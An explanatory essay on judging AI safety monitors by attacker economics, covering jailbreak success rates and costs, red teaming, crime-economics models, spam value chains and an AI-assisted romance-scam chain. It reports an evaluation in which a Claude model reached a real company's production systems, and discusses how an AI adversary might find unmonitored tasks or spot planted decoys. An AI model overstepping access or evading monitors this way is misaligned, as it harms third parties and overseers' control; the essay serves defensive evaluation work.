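# Modeling economically motivated adversaries when evaluating AI safety monitors

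## Safety monitors and attackers who work for profit

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to large AI models, and some customers want help with fraud, malware or weapons. Training a model to refuse does not stop all of them, so developers add a safety monitor, which can be a classifier, a second model or a human review process. It watches an AI system's inputs, outputs or account activity and flags or blocks harmful use. Developers test a monitor by having people or programs play the attacker, and they usually report the percentage of attacks that worked. Many real attackers want to make a profit, however, and that percentage alone is not enough to determine whether an attack is profitable.

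### What happens when a monitor flags something

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has a two-tier monitor. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a fast classifier first picks out messages related to biology and chemistry or to cybersecurity. A slower reasoning model then compares the response with a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. In some higher-risk uses, additional classifiers read Astra's activations (the numerical patterns inside the network as it produces text) and can pause the answer until a separate check clears it.

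Blocking is only one possible outcome. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) also lists adding instructions that steer the model's answer, warning the user and closing the account. Anthropic sets up some of its newer models so that a suspicious cybersecurity request falls back to an older model. Other monitoring covers whole accounts. Anthropic summarizes individual interactions and analyzes the summaries for patterns that look harmful only in aggregate. At OpenAI, trained staff review flagged accounts and conversations in context.

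Penalties tend to escalate. Under OpenAI's policy for developers who build on GPT-5, repeated high-risk requests bring an error and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the whole organization loses access. OpenAI can also block a single end user, and it asks developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. Bans are common enough that Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025, about 1,700 of which succeeded.

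These outcomes hurt an attacker to very different degrees. A blocked answer wastes one request. A ban destroys an account and the money and time spent on it, but it does little harm to someone who can open another in five minutes. A logged flag has no effect on the attacker until somebody reads the log and acts.

Developers cannot block everything that looks doubtful, because they would turn away paying customers with honest purposes. For Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, Anthropic chose a wide "safety margin", which blocks some harmless security work to stop more of the harmful kind. Each monitor also covers only certain kinds of misuse. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers do not cover fraud and scams that involve no malware, though Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of the activities it lists as out of scope, so an evaluator interested in scammers could easily test the wrong monitor.

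### Red teams and the attack success rate

A red team plays the attacker in a test and can consist of people or programs. Astra was tested by both. One measured portion of OpenAI's automated red-teaming used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the computation of the model under attack. Four private firms also looked for jailbreaks, which are prompts or techniques that get a model past its safeguards. OpenAI gave the firms a special connection that showed which stage of the safeguards had stopped them, which ordinary customers can't see. The firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches did find jailbreaks that produced help with exploit development, and the company then added mitigations.

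Red teams can also run a control evaluation, which tests whether safeguards would hold if the AI model itself were the adversary. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also distinguishes malicious users from a model that takes unauthorized actions. Assuming a profit motive helps predict only the users' behavior.

The usual score is the attack success rate, which Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define as the fraction of attacks that a judge, human or automated, rates as having drawn out the unwanted behavior. They point out that the name misleads. What researchers generally count is goals: they take a list of harmful requests and record how many the attack got fulfilled, sometimes after one try each and sometimes after hundreds. If a single try works with probability *p*, and tries are independent, then at least one of *K* tries works with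 probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

With *p* at 1 percent and *K* at 392, that comes to 98 percent. The 392 is from a real comparison, in which one research team reported a success rate of 89 percent for its own method and 31 percent for GCG, a rival that uses a model's gradients to search for a string of characters that overcomes its refusals. The team had taken the best of 392 responses for its own method and a single response for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each with the randomness of its answers turned up. At least one answer counted as a success for 83 percent of the requests.

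The judge also introduces errors. In an example from the same authors, two systems are equally vulnerable, with a true rate of 50 percent, and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on each. It errs toward "harmful" on one and toward "harmless" on the other, so the measured rates are 60 and 46 percent.

The number of tries matters most when calculating an attacker's profit, because the attacker pays for each one. An attack success rate of 98 percent within 392 tries and a rate of 1 percent on a single try can describe the same monitor, against which an attacker needs 100 tries on average to succeed once.

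### The same rate, at a loss or at a profit

Suppose a monitor lets 5 percent of harmful requests through. An attacker who sends 1,000 such requests then gets 50 usable answers. The sums below are invented, and "cost per attempt" includes labor and the accounts lost to bans.

| Success rate | Cost per attempt | Earnings per success | Spent on 1,000 attempts | Earned | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
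| 5% | $1.00 | $10 | $1,000 | $500 | −$500 |
| 5% | $0.10 | $10 | $100 | $500 | $400 |
| 5% | $1.00 | $100 | $1,000 | $5,000 | $4,000 |
| 2.5% | $0.10 | $10 | $100 | $250 | $150 |

An attacker's profit per attempt is the chance of success times the earnings from a success, minus the cost of the attempt. The first attacker loses money and the next two make money, although all three have the same success rate. In the last row, the developer has improved the monitor so that it lets through half as much, but the attacker who pays ten cents per attempt still makes a profit. Making accounts harder to get, so that each attempt cost that attacker a dollar, would have ended the scheme without any change to the monitor.

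Researchers have begun to account for the resources an attack uses. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, count its arithmetic operations. Against an 8-billion-parameter model with no safety training, three attack methods reached 100 percent success within ten steps. To succeed on half the requests, an attack that cycles through ready-made templates needed about 9 trillion operations per request on average, and GCG needed about 59 trillion. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) uses a simpler correction, a penalty for each additional step that calls the target model. The penalty lowers GCG's score by 7.0 to 8.7 percentage points and does not change the score of a method that makes a single attempt.

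*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organization FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than 75 percent of the harmful requests in at least one domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The estimated cost by random search was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and the estimated cost differed more than a hundredfold across frontier models. These estimates assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for ranking models than for predicting what an attacker would spend. An attacker also pays this cost only once per jailbreak, so the cost per request depends on how often the jailbreak is reused. Someone who uses a $58 jailbreak for 10,000 requests pays about half a cent per request,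 while someone who can use it for only ten pays $5.80.

All of this work considers the attacker's costs but not the earnings. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that real attackers choose by return on investment, but they measure only the investment, and only in computation, which may be a small expense for someone who spends mostly on wages and burned accounts. Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks also leaves out what the attacker could earn. Its scores depend on how much a technique adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to use and to find.

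### Three attackers a test can assume

Every red-team test contains an assumption about when the attacker gives up, even if nobody wrote it down.

Assuming that an attacker will spend unlimited effort helps evaluators find holes in a monitor, but it is a poor basis for judging the monitor because such an attacker is almost certain to succeed. OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model built on deep learning.

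One way to model an attacker is to give it a fixed number of attempts, *n*. OpenAI tests Astra this way against attackers that adapt over several turns of conversation, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n* attempts. Scores are easy to compare if everyone uses the same *n*, but the choice of *n* is often arbitrary. A sensible attacker would continue past 100 attempts if those attempts cost $10 in total and one success brought in $1,000, but wouldn't start if each attempt used up a $50 account and a success was worth $20.

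The profit-seeking attacker continues only while expected revenue exceeds expected cost by more than the next best use of the same effort. Written out, the condition is

expected revenue − expected cost > profit from the best alternative.

"Expected" here means averaged over good and bad luck. Because of the right-hand side, the attacker who clears $400 in the second row of the table will still leave if the same week's work against another company's model would clear $600. Timm and colleagues warn that terrorists refused by one model could try others, and attackers who work for profit have at least as much reason to. The first developer succeeds when such an attacker leaves, but the attacker may do the same harm with another model.

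An attacker who works for profit may quit after ten failures or send a million requests, depending on how much they expect to earn and spend. This attacker is therefore not a weaker version of the other two.

To use the condition, an evaluator has to estimate revenue, cost and the speed of adaptation. Speed matters because a test measures profit at only one point in time. A ban can end a scheme if the attacker needs a month to recover, but it only adds to the running costs if recovery takes an hour. Similarly, a developer's fix may remove the profit only until the attacker finds a way around it. Red teams can estimate part of the cost by recording how many harmful requests they get fulfilled for a given amount of spending (an evasion cost curve). They cannot observe revenue in a laboratory, so that evidence has to come from studies of actual criminals.

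### The case against capability-only cyber evaluations

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that cybersecurity tests leave out the attacker's perspective. It starts from the standard parts of a risk assessment: identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur, and estimating its consequences. A benchmark that shows a large language model (LLM) completing a hacking task covers the first part and some of the second. How often criminals will use the ability also depends on whether it cuts their costs, lets them attack more victims at once, needs little skill, and gets past existing defenses.

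Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. The FBI's complaint center saw no notable increase in phishing in 2023, even though ChatGPT had appeared in late 2022 and language models write good phishing emails cheaply. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a nonprofit, recorded a sudden fall after March 2023 and attributed it to the shutdown of Freenom, a service that gave away internet domain names. If losing free domains hurt phishers more than language models helped them, writing emails was probably never what held them back. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also allow that criminals may simply have been slow to adopt the new tools.

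Their case study tested ordinary chat assistants with 100 technical requests they wrote from a public catalog of real attackers' techniques, phrased neutrally, as a working programmer might. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 90 to 99 percent of these requests. The same models complied with 8 to 34 percent of a set of openly malicious cyber prompts from HarmBench, an established benchmark, which suggests that such benchmarks test for a clumsier attacker than the real one. The models' answers to the neutral requests were correct 33 to 55 percent of the time.

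Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate despite those numbers, which look alarming on their own. They reasoned that the assistants sped up known techniques for people who already had some skill, but did not cut costs much or allow attacks on a far larger scale. The rating is a judgment, and the case study does not estimate what the saved time was worth to an attacker, which is the sort of figure they want others to supply. The rating is also dated. They wrote that much higher accuracy could change their view, and by September 2026 OpenAI was describing Astra as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Their objection to the testing method does not depend on the rating.

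Their recommendations include closer work with the security teams that see real attacks, tests built on documented attacker behavior, and a comparison with what attackers can already do without AI. They also ask evaluators to report economic measures alongside capability scores. They cite the evaluation group METR as an example to follow, since it found that AI cost about one-thirtieth as much as human labor on tasks both could do. Another paper, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), does part of this. It divides attacks into stages, looks for the stages that slow attackers down, and uses experts' estimates of each stage's relative cost.

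Lukošiūtė and Swanda consider the serious objection that nobody can reliably predict which abilities criminals will adopt. A small change in technology can make an unprofitable attack profitable, and broad capability testing gives early warning. They concede that their framework probably misses important factors, but answer that researchers cannot defend against everything and need some way to choose what to prioritize.

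## Deciding which attackers to model by profit

A profit-based test is informative only about attackers who would stop if attacking became unprofitable, so an evaluator should first decide which attackers to model this way. Economists and criminologists have studied a similar question about ordinary crime since the 1960s.

### What a rational offender weighs

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated crime as an ordinary choice. A person commits an offense if its expected utility (roughly, the average satisfaction it brings) exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Criminals in this model do not need unusual motives, only different benefits and costs from other people. Becker writes the expected utility of an offense as

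*p* · *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) · *U*(*Y*),

where *p* is the probability of conviction, *f* is the punishment expressed in money, *Y* is the income from the offense, and *U* converts income into utility.

The profit-seeking attacker is a simplified version of Becker's offender who counts only money and neither likes nor dislikes risk. Against a monitor, *p* is the chance of getting caught, and *f* is the value of the account and working time the attacker loses if caught. In Becker's formula, a convicted offender keeps the income from the crime, but an attacker usually gets nothing from a request that the monitor blocks.

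Becker counts "psychic" income as well as money, so *Y* can include enjoyment. He also doesn't assume that offenders know everything or calculate quickly.

People with judicial experience commonly say that the chance of punishment deters offenders more than its severity. In Becker's model, this implies that offenders like risk. A 10 percent chance of losing $1,000 and a 20 percent chance of losing $500 both cost $100 on average, but someone who likes risk would prefer the 10 percent chance. If attackers on AI services are similar, doubling the catch rate would deter more of them than doubling the cost of each ban. This is only a guess for online attackers, because Becker's evidence comes from American data on seven felonies.

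Clarke (1997), in *Situational Crime Prevention*, borrowed from this model but criticized economists for mostly leaving out rewards with no obvious cash value, lumping very different crimes together, and assuming that offenders calculate carefully when much crime is reckless. In his account, offenders make rough decisions with limited time, ability and information, and they want status or excitement as well as money. Situational crime prevention, the approach he helped develop, makes a particular crime harder, riskier or less rewarding and does not try to reform offenders.

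Evaluators should model people who commit a specific crime, such as writing romance scams in bulk, rather than "cybercriminals" in general. Clarke describes a British city where burglars who took cash or jewelry apparently worked on foot near the center, while those who took televisions needed cars and went to newer suburbs. Clarke also separates the decision to take up a type of crime, which can take a long time, from the quick decisions people make while committing it. Red teams mostly observe the quick decisions, such as whether to retry after a block, and learn little about who would take up the crime in the first place.

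### Why attackers at scale pass up attacks that work

Security engineers often assume that an attacker will find and exploit the weakest point in a defense. Florêncio and Herley, in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2013), point out that this cannot be true of everyone on the Internet. About two billion people used it when they wrote, and most ignored most security advice, yet estimates put the share who had an account hijacked each year below 5 percent. There were far too few attackers to study each person's weaknesses. An attacker who wants money tries one method on a huge number of people, and earns

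profit = (1 − *s*) · Σ *qᵢGᵢ* − *C*(*N*).

Here *N* is the number of people attacked, *qᵢ* is the chance that the method works on person *i*, and *Gᵢ* is what the attacker would gain from that person. *C*(*N*) is the attacker's cost of reaching all *N* people, including those on whom the method fails. The chance that someone else, such as a bank's fraud team, stops the theft is *s*.

Their best-known example is a person who uses a dog's name as a bank password but escapes attack because too few others are careless in the same way. Suppose that 1 percent of people use their dog's name, that a program can find the name for 1 percent of them, and that it can find the bank username for 1 percent of those. The attacker then gets into one account per million people. If each account holds $100 and 100 attackers using the same method share the takings, each earns an average of $1 from an attack on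 a million people.

Attackers also pass up profitable methods when another is more profitable. Researchers found a way to use a European bank card without knowing its PIN, but Florêncio and Herley saw little reason for thieves to bother, since American cards worked in Europe without a PIN.

Attacks that require personal attention to each victim are especially hard to make profitable. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) considers a real spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and brought in about $2,800. If the campaign only broke even, an attacker who spent an hour on each victim at the minimum wage could reach 386 people for the same money. Personalized phishing fooled 72 percent of people in one experiment, compared with 16 percent for generic messages. That is a 4.5-fold gain, but the spammer reaches about 900,000 times as many people. To match the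 spammer's revenue, the targeted attacker would need victims worth roughly 200,000 times as much, and would also need to know who they were.

In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) uses Bayes' theorem to work out how hard it is for an attacker to find the people worth attacking. Suppose that one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and that the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed. The attacker must then find a visible sign that is about 500 times more common among people worth attacking than among everyone else. For comparison, a positive mammogram is about 14.5 times more common among women who have breast cancer than among those who don't.

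A red team's most impressive transcript is therefore weak evidence about attackers who work for profit. An attacker whose jailbreak produced one very valuable answer could still lose money over the thousands of requests needed to get another.

In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue that language models are changing these calculations, because giving each victim individual attention no longer has to take human time. They searched half a million emails from the bankrupt company Enron for secrets that a thief could sell. A conventional scanning tool cost $1.50 to run and found just over 300 passwords, with just under 70 percent of its hits correct. A language model found over 600, with more than 95 percent correct, but the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100. The extra expense was worthwhile if a password sold for more than about $0.40.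 Carlini and colleagues expect falling prices to make more such attacks profitable. They also note that a model's unreliability matters little to this kind of attacker, since a 10 percent failure rate reduces the takings by only 10 percent.

An evaluator who excludes an attack as unprofitable should repeat the profit calculation when cheaper or better models come out. The model under test may itself make the attack profitable.

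### Sorting attackers by what they want

An attacker fits the profit model if their effort rises and falls with the money they expect to make. For attackers with other goals, the modeler has to replace revenue with something else.

| Attacker | Fit | What takes the place of revenue | What limits effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud crews | Good | Nothing; they take money from victims | Costs, and better-paying schemes |
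| Resellers of model access | Good | Nothing; customers pay them | Costs, and rival sellers' prices |
| Commercial copiers | Good | Development costs saved | The price of doing the work themselves |
| Hobbyists | Partial | Enjoyment and status | Spare time and interest |
| Ideologues | Partial | Publicity or disruption | Volunteers, donations and skill |
| State services | Poor | Value of the intelligence or sabotage | Staff time and risk of exposure |
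| People seeking mass harm | Poor | No usable figure | Skill, materials and time |

Commercial copiers are companies that train their own product on the answers of someone else's model. They may never sell the answers, but each answer saves them the cost of producing similar training data another way. They should be willing to pay at most that amount for it.

Hobbyists and ideologues have long attacked computer systems. Carlini and colleagues cite the Morris worm, an early Internet attack, as an example of curiosity, and the 1996 defacement of the US Department of Justice's website as an example of ideology. For such attackers, an evaluator can replace revenue with the most time or money they would spend on an attempt. A hobbyist might spend at most two weekends on a jailbreak. That limit is a guess, so the evaluator should try several values and see whether the verdict changes.

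Attackers who don't want money also have less to do. A thief who steals a password still has to turn it into money, which Herley considers the hard part, while a vandal only has to get in. Herley discusses a journalist who lost his data when attackers spent several hours getting into his accounts and then wiped several of his devices. He doubts that they could have made money from what they had. Anyone who assumed a profit motive would have wrongly predicted that nobody would bother to attack the journalist.

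State services' budgets do not depend on what an attack earns. Carlini and colleagues leave states out of their analysis because states already have all the resources they could need. Florêncio and Herley also exclude anyone targeting one particular victim. Raising the price of an account from $1 to $50 would be a serious problem for a spammer, but a state service might hardly notice. An evaluator could count weeks of expert work instead of dollars, though the number would be hard to defend without inside knowledge.

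A profit model fits worst for attackers who want to kill on a large scale. A monitor that adds months of work may defeat some of them, but an evaluator cannot calculate when they would give up, because there is no sensible figure for what success is worth to them.

Monitors rarely identify the user, so in practice the evaluator has to sort types of misuse by who is likely to attempt them. Sending bulk scam messages appeals almost entirely to people who want money. Exploit development appeals to criminals, spies and hobbyists, so the evaluator has to model more than one motive for it.

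### When the AI model is the adversary

A control evaluation needs a different way to model the attacker's effort, because the attacker is an AI model. It doesn't buy accounts, pay wages or earn revenue, and somebody else pays for its computation. Market prices therefore don't limit how hard it tries, and no catch rate would make its attempts unprofitable.

An AI attacker may also lose very little when an attempt fails. *Failure got cheap*, a post by the blogger lucavauda, discusses an AI-driven attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A report on the attack recorded 17,600 actions, most of which achieved nothing and hid the path that worked. A crew that had to pay for each attempt might have given up. The same post describes Anthropic's check of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic found three incidents. In one, which no revenue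 estimate would have predicted, Claude Opus 4.7 gained access to the production systems of a real company that had the same name as a fictional target.

A limit on the number of attempts still makes sense if getting caught has consequences. Suppose a monitor catches each attempt with an independent probability of 5 percent. A fraudster who makes 100 attempts loses about five accounts, which costs $5 if accounts are a dollar each. If the developer withdraws an AI model the first time the monitor catches it, the model's chance of making 100 attempts undetected is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. But the model may need only one success, so the evaluator should estimate the probability that it succeeds before it is first caught.

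This limit holds whether or not the prospect of withdrawal deters the model. Becker notes that prison reduces crime partly because prisoners cannot commit offenses while inside, and withdrawal works the same way. Deterrence would require the model to expect the penalty and care about it, and a developer cannot safely assume either. The limit disappears if nobody reads the alerts, or if staff treat each catch as a glitch and restart the model.

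An AI looking for unmonitored tasks also faces Herley's problem of finding good targets. If one task in 10,000 has no working monitor and the AI wants to be 95 percent sure that a task is unmonitored before it acts, it needs a clue that is about 190,000 times more common in unmonitored tasks than in monitored ones. Herley suggests that banks create phantom accounts to waste attackers' effort, and a developer can similarly plant fake opportunities that look unmonitored. This protection fails if the model can recognize the fakes, so the evaluator has to test whether it can.

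The break-even calculation does not apply to an AI model deployed inside a company, because average returns do not matter to an adversary that needs to succeed only once. Displacement does not apply either. A fraud crew can move to a competitor when one company's monitor makes fraud too expensive, but the deployed model has no other company to move to.

### Objections to assuming a profit motive

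Criminals often misjudge what they will earn. Herley himself says that phishers visibly put in a lot of effort, with little evidence of a return. Becker and Clarke can reply that their models never required criminals to have accurate beliefs, but an evaluator who calculates actual profit will still be wrong about people who act because they overestimate what they will earn.

Because of competition, profit can predict which kinds of abuse will last and spread, even if it predicts individual behavior badly. In *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (2015), a survey of the criminal economy, Thomas, Huang and colleagues observe that criminals constantly try new schemes and that most fail. Schemes that bring in significant revenue attract imitators. However, newcomers may keep arriving who each lose money and do some harm before they quit, so evaluators should not count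 an attack as defeated when it is only slightly unprofitable.

Attackers motivated by status or boredom pose a different difficulty, because they may know that they will earn nothing. They can still respond to added effort and risk. *Opportunity makes the thief. Really?* (Clarke, 2012) reports that when Germany enforced its motorcycle helmet law, motorcycle thefts fell from 153,153 in 1980 to 54,208 in 1986. The law did not change what a stolen motorcycle was worth, but many thefts were unplanned, and a thief riding off without a helmet now attracted attention. Few of the thieves seem to have switched to other vehicles, since bicycle thefts ended the period lower and car thefts only slightly higher.

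Small obstacles may therefore stop casual misuse, but an evaluator still doesn't know how large they have to be. Prices sometimes help in estimating this. Thomas and colleagues report that YouTube removed more than two billion views from music videos controlled by Sony and Universal in 2012, and note that people buy and sell such fake popularity. Buyers have put a price on status, and the sellers are ordinary profit-seekers.

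The most serious objection is that a rare attacker can do most of the harm. Suppose that 999 attackers each do $1,000 of damage and one does $100 million. A control that deters all 999 prevents only about 1 percent of the total damage. The profit model doesn't address this problem because it considers the attacker's gain rather than the victims' loss, and the two can differ greatly. Someone who wants to destroy a hospital's records, for example, gains nothing of market value by doing so. Defenders of the profit model can say only that the 999 are still worth stopping and that the model was never meant to cover the remaining attacker.

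### Choosing the test

According to Herley, a defender should abandon the profit model if the expected gain has no limit or an attempt costs nothing, because requiring a profit then rules out no attack. The defender has to go back to assuming that the attacker will try everything. For an AI monitor, the evaluator also has to ask how much harm a single success could do.

A profit-based test is enough by itself when nearly everyone who attempts the misuse wants money, each attempt costs them something, and the developer could tolerate an occasional success. Bulk scam messages usually meet these conditions, but not if blocked requests cost nothing and new accounts are free. In that case, the evaluator should run a worst-case test until the developer makes attempts cost something.

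A worst-case test is right when one success would be intolerable, as with help toward a biological weapon, or when the AI model itself is the adversary. When the model is the adversary, the test should limit its attempts based on what the developer would actually do after catching it.

Both tests are necessary when an ability, such as exploit development, attracts both people who want money and people who don't. The evaluator should report the results separately, because the profit-based result indicates how much routine crime to expect, while the worst-case result indicates whether a determined attacker could get through. If the harm would be severe, a good profit-based result cannot make up for a bad worst-case result. If the evaluator cannot tell who the attackers are, or cannot set any upper limit on what they would gain, the evaluator should base the decision on the worst-case result.

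## Tracing how an attacker turns AI access into money

An answer from a jailbroken model earns an attacker nothing by itself. A scammer who gets a model to write love letters still needs fake dating profiles, someone to receive the victim's money and a way to withdraw it. An evaluator can map these steps as a value chain, the sequence of goods and services an attacker needs to turn an attack into money. The evaluator can then estimate the cost of each link and identify which links the safety monitor cannot observe.

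### Profit centers and support centers

In the 1990s, a spammer typically sent the emails and also chose, stored and shipped the products. Specialists now sell most of those services. Thomas and colleagues sort the resulting businesses into two groups, profit centers and support centers. Profit centers move money from victims to criminals. They range from selling counterfeit pills to willing customers, through fake antivirus software and click fraud (billing advertisers for clicks that no interested person made), to emptying bank accounts. Support centers sell services to other criminals, such as hijacked computers, web hosting and accounts in bulk.

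Support centers cost money to run, and that money must eventually come from outside the criminal economy. A chain that ends with "sells jailbroken accounts" is therefore unfinished, and the evaluator should find out what the buyers do with the accounts. The type of profit center also affects whether the criminal keeps the money, because victims of outright theft are more likely to dispute the charge.

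Thomas and colleagues illustrate the idea with a spammer who sells replica designer handbags on Twitter. The spammer buys fake accounts from someone who registers them in bulk. The account seller has suppliers too. One provides proxies, which disguise where the registrations come from. Another pays people to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out programs, and a third uses foreign SIM cards to pass text-message checks. The spammer then posts links from the accounts, and other suppliers provide the domain name and hosting for the page that the links open. An affiliate program, a business that handles everything except finding customers, runs the store. It charges the customer's credit card and has an illegal manufacturer ship the bag. The spammer typically receives 30 to 50 percent of the sale.

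Twitter can observe the accounts and posts in this chain, but not the card payment or the parcel. An AI developer similarly sees only part of the chain. Support centers, as Thomas and colleagues define them, have no credible lawful use, so a service that resells fraudulently opened model accounts would be one, but the AI developer is not. The evaluator should also include lawful suppliers in the chain, since they are often the ones who can refuse service.

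An evaluator should also mark which links in the chain an attacker could handle without buying anything. Thomas and colleagues say it is still an open question how widely criminals use underground markets, and researchers rarely observe the criminals who stay off the forums.

### From a billion spam links to three banks

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced the value chain of real spam, starting with the links in the emails. Between August and October 2010 they collected about 969 million links from seven feeds supplied by outside partners, including anti-spam companies, and from spam-sending malware they ran on their own machines.

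Most of the links were duplicates, so the researchers focused on visiting each domain at least once. Their crawler opened pages in a real browser, followed any redirects and saved what a customer would have seen. A second program recorded the servers behind each domain. They crawled only a fifth of the nearly 18 million domains, but those accounted for 98 percent of the links. Most of the remaining domains were junk that Rustock, a network of hijacked computers, had put into its emails to corrupt spam blacklists.

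Software then grouped pages whose code was nearly identical. The researchers kept the groups of pages selling pharmaceuticals, replica luxury goods or counterfeit software, which accounted for 38 percent of the links. To match these groups to affiliate programs, they looked for telltale features in the pages' code, read criminal forums and bought products.

| | Pharmaceuticals only | All three kinds of goods |
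|---|---|---|
| Links received | 346,993,046 | 365,395,278 |
| Domains | 54,220 | 69,002 |
| Groups of near-identical pages | 968 | 1,039 |
| Affiliate programs | 30 | 45 |

The researchers could not tell from the websites which banks received the money, so they placed orders. They attempted 120 purchases, each with a new prepaid Visa card, and arranged with the card issuer to see the transaction records. Of these, 76 were authorized and 56 settled, and all but seven of the settled orders arrived. No affiliate program received more than $277 from the researchers.

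Only 13 banks handled the transactions. When Levchenko and colleagues weighted the banks by the volume of spam for each program, three banks accounted for more than 95 percent of the total. The largest, Azerigazbank in Azerbaijan, accounted for more than 60 percent.

These shares are estimates because the researchers did not buy from every domain and assumed that all of a program's stores used the same bank. Their purchases supported that assumption with only two exceptions. The figures also leave out pornography and gambling, two other common subjects of spam.

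### Telling choke points from merely busy links

A choke point is a link in the value chain that has few providers and is slow or expensive to replace once lost. Counting providers shows whether a link meets the first condition. For example, 30 programs ran all 54,220 pharmacy domains, which would look like separate pharmacies to someone who counted only domains.

The second half requires knowing how easily the attacker could switch. One Russian company, NauNet, had registered almost 40 percent of the domains, but it was not a choke point because new domains cost less than a dollar each in bulk and other companies would register them. The goods that arrived came from only 13 suppliers, as many as there were banks, but Levchenko and colleagues suspected that suppliers were plentiful. Few banks, by contrast, would knowingly handle such risky sales, and opening a new merchant account took days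 or weeks. The researchers kept placing orders for four more months, and although many programs changed banks in that time, only one new bank appeared.

Levchenko and colleagues propose measuring the damage from losing a resource as

damage = cost of replacing it + revenue lost in the meantime.

They could not put exact figures on these terms, but hypothetical ones show how much the damage can vary. For a program that earns $1,000 a day, losing a $1 domain that takes an hour to replace does about $43 of damage. Losing a bank account that costs $2,000 and takes ten days to replace does $12,000 of damage.

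An AI developer can similarly group banned accounts by payment card, phone-number supplier, network address and prompt template. If 10,000 banned accounts belong to a dozen resellers, the developer should estimate how long a reseller takes to recover rather than how long one account lasts.

### How a scheme starts and what stops it growing

A value chain describes a scheme that already works. Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021), in *Silicon den*, ask how such schemes get started and why some of them grow. They compare cybercriminals to entrepreneurs and divide the growth of a crime into six stages. For a romance scam that uses AI, the stages might look like this:

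1. **Preconditions:** Language models write fluent messages, and lonely people use dating sites.
2. **Barriers to entry:** A newcomer needs model access, dating profiles and a way to receive money.
3. **Pathways to scale:** A program passes victims' messages to the model, so that one person can run hundreds of conversations.
4. **Bottlenecks:** There are not enough people willing to receive and forward the payments.
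5. **Weak defense:** Dating sites, banks and AI developers each see part of the scam, and none of them acts on it.
6. **Saturation:** Rival scammers contact the same people, who stop believing them.

Criminals also have trouble raising money. In a summary of the paper on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, the researchers describe cybercriminals as running a startup with "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall." Without investors, a gang has to fund its growth from profits. A developer might therefore stop a new scheme by imposing a cost that an established gang could easily absorb, such as the loss of 20 accounts in the first week.

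*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) uses this framework to study how criminals have adopted generative AI, drawing on a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. AI had mostly affected schemes that were already highly automated, such as manipulating search rankings, running social media bots and some romance scams. Low-skilled newcomers got little from AI coding tools because ready-made scripts already did what they wanted. Many schemes struggled to grow because of dull work such as administration, managing customers and cashing out.

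This evidence covers early adoption, and Hughes and colleagues excluded organized crime groups and states. It still gives the evaluator reason to check whether the AI model relieves a bottleneck or only improves a link that was already cheap. Phishing emails may be such a link, since phishing did not noticeably increase in the year after ChatGPT appeared.

### A chain for AI-assisted fraud

In an advance-fee scam, the victim pays a small sum in the hope of receiving a larger one, or buys a plane ticket for a supposed romantic partner who never arrives. Thomas and colleagues divide these scams into automated first messages, a period in which the scammer builds trust by hand, and a payment that the victim cannot reverse. In one study they describe, researchers used software to pose as a victim. The scammers took a day or two to reply, mostly during working hours in Nigeria, which suggests that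 people were typing the replies. A follow-up study found that the scammers relied on helpers in the United States who mailed fake checks and processed money transfers.

A language model could do much of the typing but could not replace the helpers. An evaluator might sketch the chain from AI access to money for a romance scam as follows.

| Link | What the scammer needs | What the AI developer's monitor can see |
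|---|---|---|
| Model access | Accounts, whether registered or bought | Sign-up details, payment and login patterns |
| Dating profiles | Fake accounts and photographs | The profile text, if the model writes it |
| First messages | A list of people to contact | Requests for many similar messages |
| Building trust | Time, or a program that relays messages | Both sides of the conversation, if the scammer relays it |
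| Asking for money | A believable emergency | The request, if the model writes it |
| Receiving money | Helpers with bank or transfer accounts | Nothing |
| Withdrawing money | Someone to forward the cash | Nothing |

The monitor sees the most of a scam while the scammer is building trust, but a single affectionate message looks the same whether or not the writer is honest. The request for money is much more revealing, but it is also the easiest part to hide from the monitor. A scammer who uses the model to write 200 friendly messages can write by hand the one that asks for help with a hospital bill. A red team that must use the model for the whole scam will therefore overestimate how often a monitor catches real scammers. The red team should be allowed to do any step without the model, as long as it counts the time spent.

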